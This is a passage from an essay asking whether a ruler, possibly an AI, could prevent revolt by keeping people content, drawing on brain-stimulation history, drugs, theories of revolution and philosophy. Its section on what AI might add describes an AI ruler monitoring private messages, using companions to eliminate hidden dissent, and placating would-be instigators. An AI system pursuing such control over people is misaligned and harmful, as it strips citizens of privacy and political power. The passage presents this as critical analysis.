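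Electrodes nearer the front of the brain had a different effect. One rat pressed the pedal about 1,000 times a day whether it had access for one hour or all 24, and seemed to have had enough. This is closer to contentment than the behaviour of the rat that pressed until it fell asleep. That rat clearly wanted more stimulation but may not have enjoyed it.

### Electrodes in human patients

People can say what the current feels like. The Yale physiologist José Delgado collected early reports from patients, most of whom had electrodes because of severe mental or neurological illness. Delgado (1969), in *Physical Control of the Mind*, summarises results from 65 people with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease, who had 643 electrode contacts between them:

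| Effect of stimulation | Contacts |
|---|---|
| Relaxed and at ease, or a little sleepy | 360 |
| Good mood and slight euphoria, with normal behaviour | 31 |
| Euphoria beyond normal limits | 8 |
| Pleasure on some occasions, displeasure on others | 38 |
| Complete satisfaction, with no wish for more for a time | 3 |
| Anxiety, sadness, fear or other unpleasant reactions | About 200 |

More than half the contacts produced something like calm, which would suit a ruler better than euphoria. But nearly a third produced distress. The tests were also brief and done in hospital, so they are weak evidence of how anyone would feel after a year.

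Patients who controlled the current themselves did not always find it satisfying. For 17 weeks, one man with narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly, carried a stimulator with several buttons. He most often pressed the one that made him feel as if he were building up to an orgasm. He never had one, and the button often left him impatient and anxious, although it greatly relieved his narcolepsy. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, which reports on this man and a second patient, concludes that people will stimulate themselves very frequently for reasons other than pleasure.

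In the worst case on record, a 48-year-old American woman with a brain electrode to relieve chronic pain discovered that it also gave her erotic sensations. *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (Mind Hacks, 2008) quotes the medical report. At her worst, she used the device all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger that turned the dial. She sometimes begged others to limit her access, then demanded the device back. Over two years she became anxious and almost completely inactive. Portenoy and colleagues (1986) concluded in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* that deep brain stimulation can be addictive.

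A woman in that condition would not start an opposition party. But she was not content, and she had lost what Bales calls power-to, the ability to lead a decent daily life.

### Wanting without liking

Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, explains how someone can crave a thing without enjoying it. He distinguishes "liking", the pleasure a reward gives, from "wanting", the urge to get it. The two normally go together, but they rely on different parts of the brain.

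"Wanting" depends on a large, robust brain network that uses the chemical messenger dopamine, while "liking" depends on a few small "hotspots". Each hotspot is about a cubic millimetre in a rat and probably about a cubic centimetre in a person. Injecting opioids or certain other chemicals into a rat's hotspot can double or triple its pleasure reactions, but dopamine never does. The same injection just outside the hotspot increases only "wanting". The hotspots also have to act together. If researchers stimulate one and suppress another, the extra pleasure disappears, though the extra "wanting" may remain.

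Berridge thinks the famous reward electrodes mostly increased "wanting". When experimenters stimulated rats without making them work for it, the animals suddenly began to eat, drink or mate, whereas a satisfied animal should have stopped. People can behave similarly. When doctors first switched on one woman's electrode, she talked nonstop, and with further stimulation she fell in love with two neurologists. A man with an electrode in his reward system realised that he had never seen Cologne Cathedral and went the next day. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that changing dopamine levels doesn't reliably change how much animals or people like a reward.

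Some of Delgado's patients said that the current felt good, so electrodes can give pleasure. But strong "wanting" is much easier to produce, and it is a poor way to keep people politically quiet. In rats with artificially high dopamine, this wanting surges when a sign of reward appears and fades within about a minute after the sign is removed. People in such a state might be easily tempted and hard to satisfy, and some of them might want power.

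Reducing "wanting" would be a more promising way to make people passive. Berridge suggests that too little of it may cause the loss of motivation in depression and schizophrenia. People who lack motivation often struggle to work, which would once have made this method useless to a ruler. Their inability to work would matter less to a ruler whose machines did the work, as long as something also looked after the people.

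### Delgado's psychocivilized society

Delgado subtitled his 1969 book *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*. In *A distinguished but controversial career*, Blackwell quotes Delgado's hope for "a less cruel, happier and better man" and says the resulting controversy ended Delgado's career in the United States.

Delgado's programme relied much more on teaching than on surgery. In *Science and Human Values*, he proposed planning children's upbringing from infancy with the help of brain research. As the children grew up, adults would explain what had shaped their personalities and why, so that the children could choose to think differently. He argued that nobody is born free, and that a society that wants free people has to teach them to be free. He also disputed Marcuse's division of needs into true and false. He wrote that a baby gets all its ideas from parents and culture, so he could not see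 where Marcuse's untouched "inner man" would come from.

Delgado was modest about what electrodes could do. A train of identical pulses carries no ideas, so it can't teach anyone the piano or a language. He also wrote that it could not change a person's political ideology or national loyalties. Yet elsewhere in the book he called the individual "defenseless against direct manipulation of the brain". For example, a patient could not stop electrical stimulation from bending his hand.

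Both statements can be true, because a current might override a movement or a mood without changing beliefs. That may be enough for a ruler, since a citizen could still think the government was illegitimate but feel too comfortable to do anything about it.

In 1972 another researcher, the psychiatrist Robert Heath, did try to change what a patient wanted. He used pleasurable brain stimulation to encourage a 24-year-old gay man, who had been in hospital repeatedly with suicidal depression, to have sex with a female prostitute. The man did, but this doesn't show that his desires had changed for good. Mind Hacks calls the study one of the more distasteful episodes in the history of "gay conversion therapy". The study also illustrates how whoever controls the stimulation decides which desires need correcting.

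### The patient who asked to be happier

Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons connect electrodes in the brain to a battery under the skin, is now a standard treatment for Parkinson's disease. Doctors have also tried it for severe mental illness. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes a 33-year-old German with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. He had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. After a battery change, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his feelings from 1 to 10:

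| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They settled on 3 volts, which made him feel roughly normal. The next day he asked to go home a "little happier". Synofzik refused, telling him to leave room for natural changes of mood. The man went home at 3 volts, came to a few check-ups and then disappeared.

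In *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), Synofzik and two colleagues wrote that raising someone's mood this way was not necessarily wrong, but they saw no evidence that it would benefit this patient in the long run. His ratings support their caution, since a single volt separated bliss from near panic. The ratings also came from only one patient, who knew the voltage was changing, and nobody found out whether he would still have scored 10 after a month at 4 volts.

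The American neurologist Helen Mayberg, who helped to introduce deep brain stimulation for depression, aims to bring patients "from minus 10 to 0" rather than to make them happy. She targets area 25, a small brain region that she believes is overactive in depressed people. Her first patient, in 2003, felt a sudden calm that reminded her of the first shoots of spring. The calm vanished when the current stopped. Another patient went home and waited for euphoria, until Mayberg explained that none was coming and that she would have to build a life for herself.

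The treatment's long-term value is uncertain. In 2017 Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues published a trial of Mayberg's approach in which 90 patients received implants. After six months, 20% of those with the current on had improved substantially, against 17% of those with it off. Many more improved over the next two years, but by then everyone had the current on, so there was no comparison group. In 2025 Valerie Voon and colleagues reported that half of 26 patients in China had improved substantially with electrodes in other parts of the brain, but this study had no comparison group either. Focused ultrasound, which can reach deep parts of the brain without surgery, is at an earlier stage. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin reported in 2025 that 29 people with depression, anxiety or trauma felt less distress after three weeks of it, but all of them knew they were getting the real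 treatment.

Cost is another obstacle. Nautilus puts the device at $20,000 and the operation and hospital care at $50,000 to $100,000. Fitting everyone in a country of ten million would cost between $700 billion and $1.2 trillion, not counting replacement batteries. Nobody could afford to rule this way now, though cheaper devices and robot surgeons might remove this obstacle.

Unlike a cash payment, an implant would also let a ruler take away a citizen's satisfaction instantly, if the feeling disappears when the current stops. A citizen who obeyed because she feared losing the stimulation would be responding to a threat, so the ruler would be coercing her rather than keeping her content.

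### Drugs in ordinary use

Drugs are far cheaper, and hundreds of millions of people already take them to change how they feel. The strongest have the same drawback as the woman's electrode. Opioids give pleasure and benzodiazepines relieve anxiety, but with regular use the brain adapts and the same dose has less effect, which is called tolerance. Stopping brings withdrawal, which can include severe anxiety, sleeplessness and, with benzodiazepines, seizures. A government that supplied such drugs would have power over its citizens, but many of them would be ill.

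Antidepressants cause fewer problems, but their effects are also weaker. In 2018, Andrea Cipriani and colleagues combined 522 trials covering more than 116,000 depressed adults and found that all 21 drugs they examined worked better than a placebo. The average advantage was 0.3 of a standard deviation, so a typical patient on a drug ended up better off than about 62% of those on a placebo. Most of the trials lasted about eight weeks. Some patients benefit a great deal, but the drugs treat an illness, and there is little reason to expect them to make healthy people happy.

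The effect of antidepressants on motivation may be more relevant to political quiet. Many people who take them say they feel both sadness and joy less strongly. Depression can cause this too, so in a study published in 2023, Christelle Langley and colleagues gave 66 healthy volunteers either the common antidepressant escitalopram or a placebo for at least three weeks. Those on the drug responded less to rewards and penalties when learning which choices were best, while their attention and memory seemed unaffected. This was a small change on a laboratory task, and it doesn't show that the volunteers cared less about anything in their own lives.

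GLP-1 medicines such as semaglutide, which millions of people take for diabetes or to lose weight, reduce appetite, and some users say they have also lost interest in alcohol or shopping. In 2025, Christian Hendershot and colleagues tested semaglutide on 48 adults with alcohol problems. Over nine weeks, those on the drug craved alcohol less and drank less on days when they drank, although they did not drink on fewer days. So semaglutide can reduce at least one kind of "wanting" besides hunger.

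A general loss of desire should show up in the large weight-loss trials, because the first item on their depression questionnaire is "little interest or pleasure in doing things". An analysis of four of these trials found no increase in depressive symptoms among people on semaglutide. The trials left out people with recent serious depression, and the questionnaire would probably miss a slight loss of interest in local politics. But there is no good evidence that these drugs are making whole populations apathetic.

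### Genes and a higher baseline

Some people seem to have been born content. In 2019 a team led by researchers at University College London described a Scottish woman, Jo Cameron, who at 66 felt almost no pain and scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She had needed hardly any painkillers after a hand operation that most patients find very painful. She was missing a stretch of DNA in a gene that the team named *FAAH-OUT*, and she had a fairly common variant in its neighbour, *FAAH*. Together these differences seem to reduce an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a natural chemical that acts on the same receptors as cannabis.

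Cameron had worked as a teacher and raised a family, so her calm had not stopped her from functioning. It did have drawbacks, since she often burned herself without noticing until she smelled the burning, and she had always been forgetful. But she is one person, and many things besides two genetic features could have made her cheerful.

Copying her biology has proved difficult. Drugs that block the same enzyme raised anandamide levels but relieved pain less than hoped, and one of them killed a volunteer in a French trial in 2016, probably because it also affected other enzymes. In twin studies, genetic differences account for roughly a third of the variation in people's wellbeing. Most of these differences come from a great many variants with tiny effects rather than a single gene.

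In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce proposed using biotechnology to abolish suffering and raise everyone's baseline mood. People would still have better and worse days, so they could tell when something was going wrong, but even their worst days would be better than today's best. Pearce rejects *soma*, the drug in *Brave New World*, because it keeps people docile, and he expects people with naturally high spirits to be harder to dominate.

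Genetic change would be a slow way for a ruler to make a population content. Editing embryos would leave every living adult unchanged, so the ruler would have to wait decades for the first contented generation of voters.

### Whether happier people are quieter

Pearce may be right about high spirits. Using data from several countries, Claudia Landwehr and Christopher Ojeda found in 2021 that people with more symptoms of depression were less likely to vote. Depression drains the energy and confidence that politics requires. In the United States, Patrick Flavin and Michael Keane found in 2012 that people who were more satisfied with their lives were more likely to vote and to participate in politics in other ways. Life satisfaction was linked to participation about as strongly as education was.

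These are correlations, and money or good health could explain part of them, but the biological evidence supports the same conclusion. *Dopamine and Beyond* describes a rat working for brain stimulation as the opposite of depressed, since the rat is full of energy and expectation while a depressed person can hardly begin anything. Mayberg compares her treatment to taking a foot off the brake. If a government cured depression throughout the country, more people might run for office and attend public meetings.

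Contentment can reduce the wish for change, as it did among East Germans who watched Western television. The kind of improvement seems to matter. Television removed a reason to leave, whereas relief from depression restores people's energy to act on their remaining complaints. A treatment that dulled anger or the sense of reward might make people more passive, even if they felt no happier. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to a drug or a placebo, then recording whether they voted, went to meetings or signed petitions.

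### What AI might add

Today's methods fall well short of *soma*. Advanced AI might be able to design much better ones, but this is conjecture, and some versions of it are more plausible than others.

The most plausible of these means is a brain stimulation device that adjusts itself. Delgado suggested in 1969 that a computer might recognise patterns of brain activity linked to anxiety, depression or rage, and respond by stimulating an area that suppresses them. In 2021 doctors in San Francisco reported treating one woman with severe depression this way, using an implant that delivered a short pulse whenever it detected a pattern linked to her symptoms. Better software could help such devices suit each person and adjust as the brain adapts. Delgado's objection that electrical stimulation does not convey ideas would still apply.

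A pill that raised "liking" for decades with no tolerance, craving or loss of initiative is much more speculative. No known law of biology forbids it, and Cameron's case suggests that lasting calm is at least compatible with an ordinary life. An AI system could propose millions of candidate molecules, but finding out what the best ones do to people after ten years would take ten years of testing, unless AI could predict the effects from biology alone. A ruler who skipped the tests would risk making the population sick or restless.

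### Legal protection for the brain

Lawmakers have started to protect mental privacy (control over information about one's own brain activity) and mental integrity (freedom from unwanted interference with that activity). Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator through a headset. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024.

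In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the first global recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which does not bind any government. It calls for protecting mental privacy and freedom of thought, advises against non-medical use on children, and warns employers against using the technology to monitor staff.

Most of these rules depend on consent, which is a weak safeguard against rule by contentment. The German patient asked for a higher voltage, and only his doctor's judgement stood in the way. A government that offered such a setting to everyone might not have to force it on anyone.

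Mental privacy could matter more than it seems to. Underhill's lie to the humanoids in *With Folded Hands* would have been useless if they had been able to read his mood from his brain. Unhappy people under real dictatorships have often hidden their opinions until it was safe to voice them, and they would lose that protection if their rulers could read their moods.

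## Why comfortable populations still rebel

People under real dictatorships have often looked content until shortly before they rebelled, and some were not poor. Millions of French workers went on strike in May 1968 after two decades of fast growth. In 2019, huge crowds marched against the government of Hong Kong, one of the richest cities in the world. Hardship can't explain these revolts, so researchers have looked at what people compare their lives with, how much they value control, and what they hide from their rulers.

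### Comparison and expectation

In 1840, Tocqueville imagined a mild, guardian-like despotism. In his later book on the French Revolution, *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), he argued that the reign of Louis XVI had been the most prosperous period of the old monarchy, and that this prosperity hastened the monarchy's fall. He thought people endure a hardship patiently while it seems inevitable but find it intolerable once they can imagine escaping it. According to a University of Oregon lecture page, this implies that the middle classes turned against the regime while they were growing richer and gaining better access to its privileges.

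Tocqueville also wrote that the most dangerous moment for a bad government is usually when it begins to reform. Holmes (1992) writes in *Treasures of Hate and Envy* that Western commentators on the end of communism quoted this line more often than any other.

In 2015, Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Tricia Olsen tested this idea on the 1861 emancipation of Russia's serfs. They compared unrest among former serfs with unrest among other peasants, before and after the reform, and found a large increase among the former serfs. This was partly because the reform raised their hopes, and partly because it disappointed them, as local nobles had skewed the terms in their own favour. A more generous reform might have caused less unrest.

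The American political scientist James Davies proposed in 1962 that revolution is most likely when a long period of improvement ends in a short, sharp reversal. He called this pattern the J-curve. Suppose incomes rise by 5% a year for ten years, from 100 to 163, and people expect this to continue. If incomes then fall by 10% a year for two years, people will have 132 when they expected 180. They may feel deprived even though they are still almost a third richer than when the boom began.

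Ted Gurr made the J-curve part of a broader theory in *Why Men Rebel* (1970). He argued that people rebel because of relative deprivation, a gap between what they think they are entitled to and what they think they can get. The Dupuy Institute's *Why Men Rebel?* (2016) recalls the pattern in data from about 1948 to 1968. Rich countries were very stable, and very poor countries were less stable. The least stable were countries in between that had been getting richer, and they became unstable when growth stopped.

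*Income Growth and Revolutions* (Knutsen, 2014) examined a longer record, covering 150 countries between 1919 and 2003, and supports only part of this. Revolutions were more frequent after J-curves, in which a slump follows a long boom, and after a pattern Gurr had described, in which living standards fall while expectations stay the same. But economic crises explained most of both results, so a slump seems to make revolution more likely whether or not a long boom came before it.

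National growth figures don't measure whether people feel cheated, so psychologists have asked them directly. The idea of relative deprivation came from surveys of American soldiers in the Second World War. Men in the Air Corps were promoted much faster than the military police but were more frustrated about promotion. The researchers attributed this to the airmen comparing themselves with other airmen, many of whom had already been promoted.

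*A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation*, by Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues, combined 210 studies, with 186,073 participants, of the feeling of being worse off than one should be. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, this feeling had an average correlation of 0.11 to 0.17 with outcomes such as protest, prejudice and poor health. The figure rose to 0.23 in studies that used better measures and matched the grievance to the behaviour. Matching matters because someone who thinks his group is worse off than it should be may protest with others, while someone who feels only personally deprived may take a second job or steal. A correlation of 0.23 still accounts for only about 5% of the differences in what people do.

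How people explain a disadvantage may matter more than how large it is. Smith and Huo (2014) stress whether people think they deserve the disadvantage and whether anything can change. In *Toward an integrative social identity model of collective action*, Martijn van Zomeren and colleagues pooled 182 results and found that people were more likely to act together if they felt an injustice, believed that action could work, or identified with the group. Each had a medium-sized effect.

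A ruler could therefore leave a large inequality in place if people thought it was fair or permanent. Friendly relations between advantaged and disadvantaged groups might also help him. In eight unpublished studies that Shum (2025) combined, members of disadvantaged groups were slightly less inclined to take collective action if they had indirect contact with the better-off, such as knowing of friendships between the groups.

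An AI ruler might also avoid some comparisons that have harmed human rulers, since it has no palace or privileged children. But its subjects could still compare their lives with how they lived a year earlier. If it had raised living standards for decades, they might think it owed them further improvement.

### Control for its own sake

People might also resent having no say even if they had nothing else to complain about. This is hard to test because control usually brings better results, and people may want it only for that reason. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a way to separate the desire for control itself from the desire for better results.

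In one experiment, a person could choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it, or hand both decisions to a partner. More effort cost more but made success more likely. The first person stated the minimum effort he would require from the partner before giving up control. At that minimum, keeping control and giving it up should have been equally attractive to him.

The researchers then turned each of the two options into a lottery with the same prizes and odds as the original. Nobody controlled anything in these lotteries, so a person who had wanted control only for the money should have valued them equally. Most people valued the lottery based on giving up control more highly, by an average of 16.7%. That difference was how much they had been sacrificing to make the decision themselves.

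David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler found a similar price in the same year. Their participants could bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's, and gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to bet on themselves.

The reason people pay this is less clear. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) distinguished desires for power, independence from others and self-reliance. In both France and Japan, only self-reliance had a significant effect. *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023) found that the value people put on control varied with the stakes and the risk, and that dislike of paternalism was not a significant motive.

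These results are less comforting for supporters of democracy than they seem. People in the laboratory were controlling their own earnings, and citizens of the comfortable country still control their private lives. One vote among ten million gives a citizen little self-reliance. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, found that an overwhelming majority of 4,902 people in ten countries valued freedom for its own sake. But the participants were comparing sets of options, and a ruler could offer people many options without giving them any power over him.

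Losing control may provoke people more than never having it. In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm called the urge to restore a threatened or removed freedom "reactance". When Dade County in Florida banned phosphate detergents in the early 1970s, shoppers in Miami rated the banned products more highly than did shoppers in Tampa, where stores still sold them.

Reactance tends to be weaker when a restriction seems certain. In 2012 Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons told people about a new restriction, such as a lower speed limit. People who heard it would definitely take effect tended to rationalise it, while those who heard it might still fail became more hostile to it. This fits Tocqueville's remark about hardships that seem inevitable and Elster's fox, who stops wanting grapes he can't reach. A ruler might therefore meet the most resistance while people still think they can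 stop him, and much less afterwards.

### Quiet that misleads rulers

Sometimes the discontent is already there and nobody can see it. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, tried to explain why revolutions that look inevitable afterwards surprise almost everyone at the time. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fell 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

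In Kuran's model, each person has a private preference, x, which runs from 0 for complete agreement with the government to 1 for complete agreement with the opposition. In public, he has to back one side. Lying about his views costs him some integrity, but each side also rewards its supporters, and the rewards grow with its size. If S is the share of people he expects to back the opposition, and all these benefits rise at the same steady rate, his choices are worth:

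- S + x for backing the opposition
- (1 − S) + (1 − x) for backing the government

He therefore switches to the opposition when S is greater than 1 − x. Someone with a private preference of 0.6 switches when he expects more than 40% of people to oppose the government, and someone at 0.9 switches when he expects more than 10% to.

Now suppose that everybody is at 0.9 and nobody expects any opposition. The whole population will publicly support a government it privately dislikes. A believable rumour that 11% have changed sides would be enough to make everyone oppose the government. The ruler would have seen no warning, because only people's expectations of each other had changed.

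Kuran applied the same argument to 1989 in *Now out of Never*, where he wrote that East Europeans had misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had 91,000 full-time employees in the 1980s, according to the DDR Museum. The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk writes in the German periodical APuZ (2019) that most East Germans began 1989 without hope and that only a small minority was working for change. By October, tens of thousands were marching in Leipzig.

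Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern point out in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* that no group had organised the mass gathering in Leipzig on 9 October. They argue that people joined partly because they overestimated their chances. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann thinks their survey data are inadequate for such conclusions. People who remember a successful revolution may indeed forget how hopeless it once looked.

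Researchers can now estimate how much people hide their views. In a list experiment, half the respondents see a few harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I support the president". The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without any individual revealing their view.

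The results of list experiments vary widely between countries. Timothy Frye and colleagues ran them in Russia in 2015 and found that President Putin's reported approval of more than 80% was at most about 10 points too high. In China, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported in 2024 that support for the Communist Party was around 90% when they asked directly but between 50% and 70% in list experiments. Much of the support for an authoritarian government can be sincere, but a very high approval figure alone can't show how much.

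The anthropologist James Scott described how people conceal their views. *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009), by the philosopher Daniel Little, explains Scott's terms. The "public transcript" is how subordinate people speak and behave in front of the powerful. The "hidden transcript" is what they say among themselves, in slave quarters or back streets, where they mock the people they bow to in public. Scott thought many scholars had mistaken the public performance for real consent.

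Lukes's idea that power can shape people's desires may therefore apply to fewer cases than it seems. But Scott may also have overestimated how much people resist. A reader of Little's article cites the political theorist Timothy Mitchell, who objected that peasants may grumble and pilfer because they believe their exploitation is inevitable. People who joke about a ruler but never expect to remove him pose little threat to him.

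The anthropologist's argument is also a reason to treat silence as better evidence of what people think in a gentle society than in a harsh one. Cochrane quotes Scott's rule that "the more menacing the power, the thicker the mask." Citizens of the comfortable country have little to fear from the police, so they have less reason to hide their views. Their silence is still imperfect evidence, since people also hide opinions to keep friends or avoid seeming ungrateful.

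### One person in a hundred

A revolt also depends on how willingness to act varies across the population. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must join a riot before he decides that joining is worth the risk.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins him, their example brings in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. He then changed one person's threshold from 1 to 2. Now the riot ends with one rioter, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would report a radical mob in the first case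 and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

Average contentment is therefore a poor predictor of what a crowd will do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) compare Granovetter's first crowd with one where everyone has a threshold of 1, meaning they will act once one other person has. The second crowd is much more willing to act on average, but it does nothing because nobody will go first.

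The same arithmetic applies when a ruler makes people more comfortable. If comfort raises everyone's threshold by one, the first crowd has no instigator and nobody riots. If it makes only the 50 most cautious people completely loyal, the other 50 still riot. A ruler therefore gains less by pleasing people who were never likely to rebel than by satisfying the few who might start a riot.

Real people don't follow these thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko point out that Granovetter did not test his model, and they added a little randomness to it. At one of the levels of randomness they used, someone who would otherwise wait for two others to join has about a 45% chance of joining when he sees only one. The riot that stopped at one person would probably start again. With enough time and a large enough population, a revolt can begin without any obvious cause.

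Expecting more people to join a protest can make someone less likely to go. Before a march in Hong Kong in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some university students how many of their fellow students planned to attend. Those who learned that the number was higher than they had thought became less likely to go themselves, apparently because they felt their own attendance mattered less. The march was a legal annual event, so safety in numbers mattered less than it would in a riot. Still, the result is a reason not to treat threshold models, in which people join once enough others have, as a general law of protest.

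### Rich societies that rebelled

The following cases differ greatly in income, and none of them was a pure case of rule by contentment.

| Case | Output per person | Main grievances | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1968 | High for its time and growing by about 5% a year | University rules, pay and authority at work | Pay rises, then an election victory for the government |
| Bahrain, 2011 | Over $20,000 | Exclusion of the Shia majority from power | Force ended the protests |
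| Hong Kong, 2019 | About $48,000 | Extradition to mainland China, police conduct and limited elections | Government withdrew the bill; Beijing imposed a security law in 2020 |
| Qatar since 2011 | Over $70,000 | Few that people voice in public | No mass revolt |
| Nepal, 2025 | About $1,400 | Corruption, lack of jobs and a social media ban | Prime minister resigned on the second day |

In March 1968 the journalist Pierre Viansson-Ponté wrote in *Le Monde* that France was bored. Two months later, students were fighting the police in Paris and at least seven million workers were on strike. The government, employers and unions agreed to raise the minimum wage by 35%, but many strikers at first rejected the deal. Some wanted more say in how their workplaces ran, which a pay rise could not give them. Yet in June voters kept the government in power, giving President de Gaulle's party a large majority.

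Bahrain's king tried to prevent protests in February 2011 by promising every family 1,000 dinars, about $2,650, but people protested days later anyway. Most citizens of Bahrain are Shia Muslims, while the royal family is Sunni, and the army and police largely exclude Shia recruits. Paying every family the same amount did not address this exclusion. The protests fit the finding that people protest about how others treat their group more than about their own position.

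In Hong Kong, unemployment was below 3% when the protests began in June 2019. The protesters' five demands included an inquiry into the police and fully free elections. None concerned housing, though some commentators blamed the city's extremely high housing costs, which may have added to young people's anger. That November, pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the 18 district councils in a secret ballot with a turnout of 71%, so many people who never marched evidently agreed with those who did. They feared losing liberties they already had, as the theory of reactance would predict.

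Qatar is a rich autocracy with little open unrest. In 2011 its government raised the pay of citizens in state jobs by 60%, and no uprising followed. In 2021 Qataris elected most of an advisory council for the first time. Three years later, about 90% of voters approved constitutional changes that ended those elections, according to the official results. The vote might be the clearest recent example of comfortable people willingly giving up power, but it might also reflect preference falsification, since few Qataris would risk openly opposing the emir's proposal.

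In 2021, Qatar's election law barred many members of the Al Murrah tribe from voting, and some of them protested. Even a weak council mattered to people who learned that they could not vote for it. The authorities detained several people, so Qatar's quiet depends partly on coercion. Most of the country's residents are foreign workers, whom the government can deport.

Nepal is a useful contrast because its people are poor. In September 2025 the government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp, which many families used to talk to relatives working abroad. Young people had already been sharing videos of politicians' children enjoying expensive cars and holidays. Protests followed, and police killed 19 people on the first day. The next day, crowds burned parliament and the prime minister resigned.

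Like China's Instagram block, the ban took away something people used every day. But Nepalis also had corruption and unemployment to protest about. Such bans and envy of rich families can also drive revolts in poor countries, so they don't explain what is distinctive about revolts in rich ones.

### How common such revolts are

We cannot tell much about how often comfortable people rebel from France, Bahrain and Hong Kong alone, since choosing years of rebellion makes any population look rebellious. A fair count would also include the places and decades in which comfortable people stayed quiet. Of the six Gulf monarchies, only Bahrain's came close to losing control in 2011, although Oman and Kuwait also had protests.

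Knutsen's study avoids this problem because it includes countries and years without revolts. He found some evidence that people in richer countries attempted fewer revolutions, but the result was not robust and may have come from oil income in particular. Income had no overall effect on whether revolutions succeeded. His clearest finding was that slow short-term growth made both attempted and successful revolutions more likely. Iran's uprising of January 2026 fits this pattern. It grew out of protests Tehran shopkeepers began days earlier over the collapse of the currency, and the security forces killed thousands of people.

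Wealth alone therefore protects a ruler less than steady growth does. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that dictatorships were most fragile at middle incomes and more durable again at higher ones, but few dictatorships had become that rich, and several of those had oil. A ruler whose machines could prevent recessions might remove the most reliable trigger of revolution. Comfortable people would still have grievances like those in Hong Kong and Bahrain, which did not come from a lack of money and could not be settled with it.

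### A ruler who knows what people want

Past rulers could seldom tell loyalty from fear. An AI system that read private messages, or talked with every citizen each evening, might be able to tell them apart. It could notice a complaint while only a few people shared it and deal with the cause before anyone marched. In Granovetter's square, it would need to find and satisfy only the person with threshold 1, or a few more to allow for chance, which would take far fewer resources than pleasing everyone.

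AI companions could also remove the places where people develop a hidden transcript, the criticism of the powerful that they share only among themselves. Slaves could talk freely in their quarters because their masters were absent, but someone with an AI companion may never be alone with friends. People who knew the system was listening might conceal more, as they did from the Stasi, but people who trusted it would have no reason to.

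Kuran takes private preferences as given, so his result would change if a ruler could alter them. If a person's private preference fell from 0.9 to 0.4, they would wait for opposition to reach 60% rather than 10% before joining it. If the change lasted, discontent would be rarer as well as better hidden. But the persuasion experiments give little reason to expect one conversation to change preferences for long, and the effect of years of persuasion is untested.

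A ruler can also know what people think and still be unable to satisfy them. East Germany's secret youth surveys recorded a steep fall in young people's attachment to the state in the late 1980s, but the leaders could not act on this without granting freedoms that threatened their rule. An AI ruler would face the same problem with anyone who wanted power itself, unless it could change that wish.

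A system that supplied everyone's income, medicine and companionship might create a new risk of mass protest. In a normal year it could deal with discontented people one by one. But if it failed badly, everyone would suffer on the same day and know that everyone else was suffering too. People would become more willing to protest at the same time, and a ruler that had prevented small protests for decades would have no experience of handling a large one.

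## Whether a contented life without power is a bad one

An AI ruler might prevent revolt by making people as happy as they say they are. In *Brave New World*, Mond and the Savage disagree about whether such people are missing anything. Philosophers have argued about this too. Some of their arguments concern welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it, and others concern freedom, which someone might lack even when her life is going well.

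### The experience machine

The best-known argument that happiness is not enough is *The Experience Machine* (1974), by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate a woman's brain so that she thought she was writing a great novel or making a friend, while she was really floating in a tank. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two. While inside, she doesn't know she is in a tank. Others can plug in too, so nobody outside needs her.

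Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and gave three reasons. People want to do certain things, not only to experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the machine is neither brave nor cowardly. Nozick therefore called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Finally, the machine confines people to a man-made world, while many want contact with something deeper.

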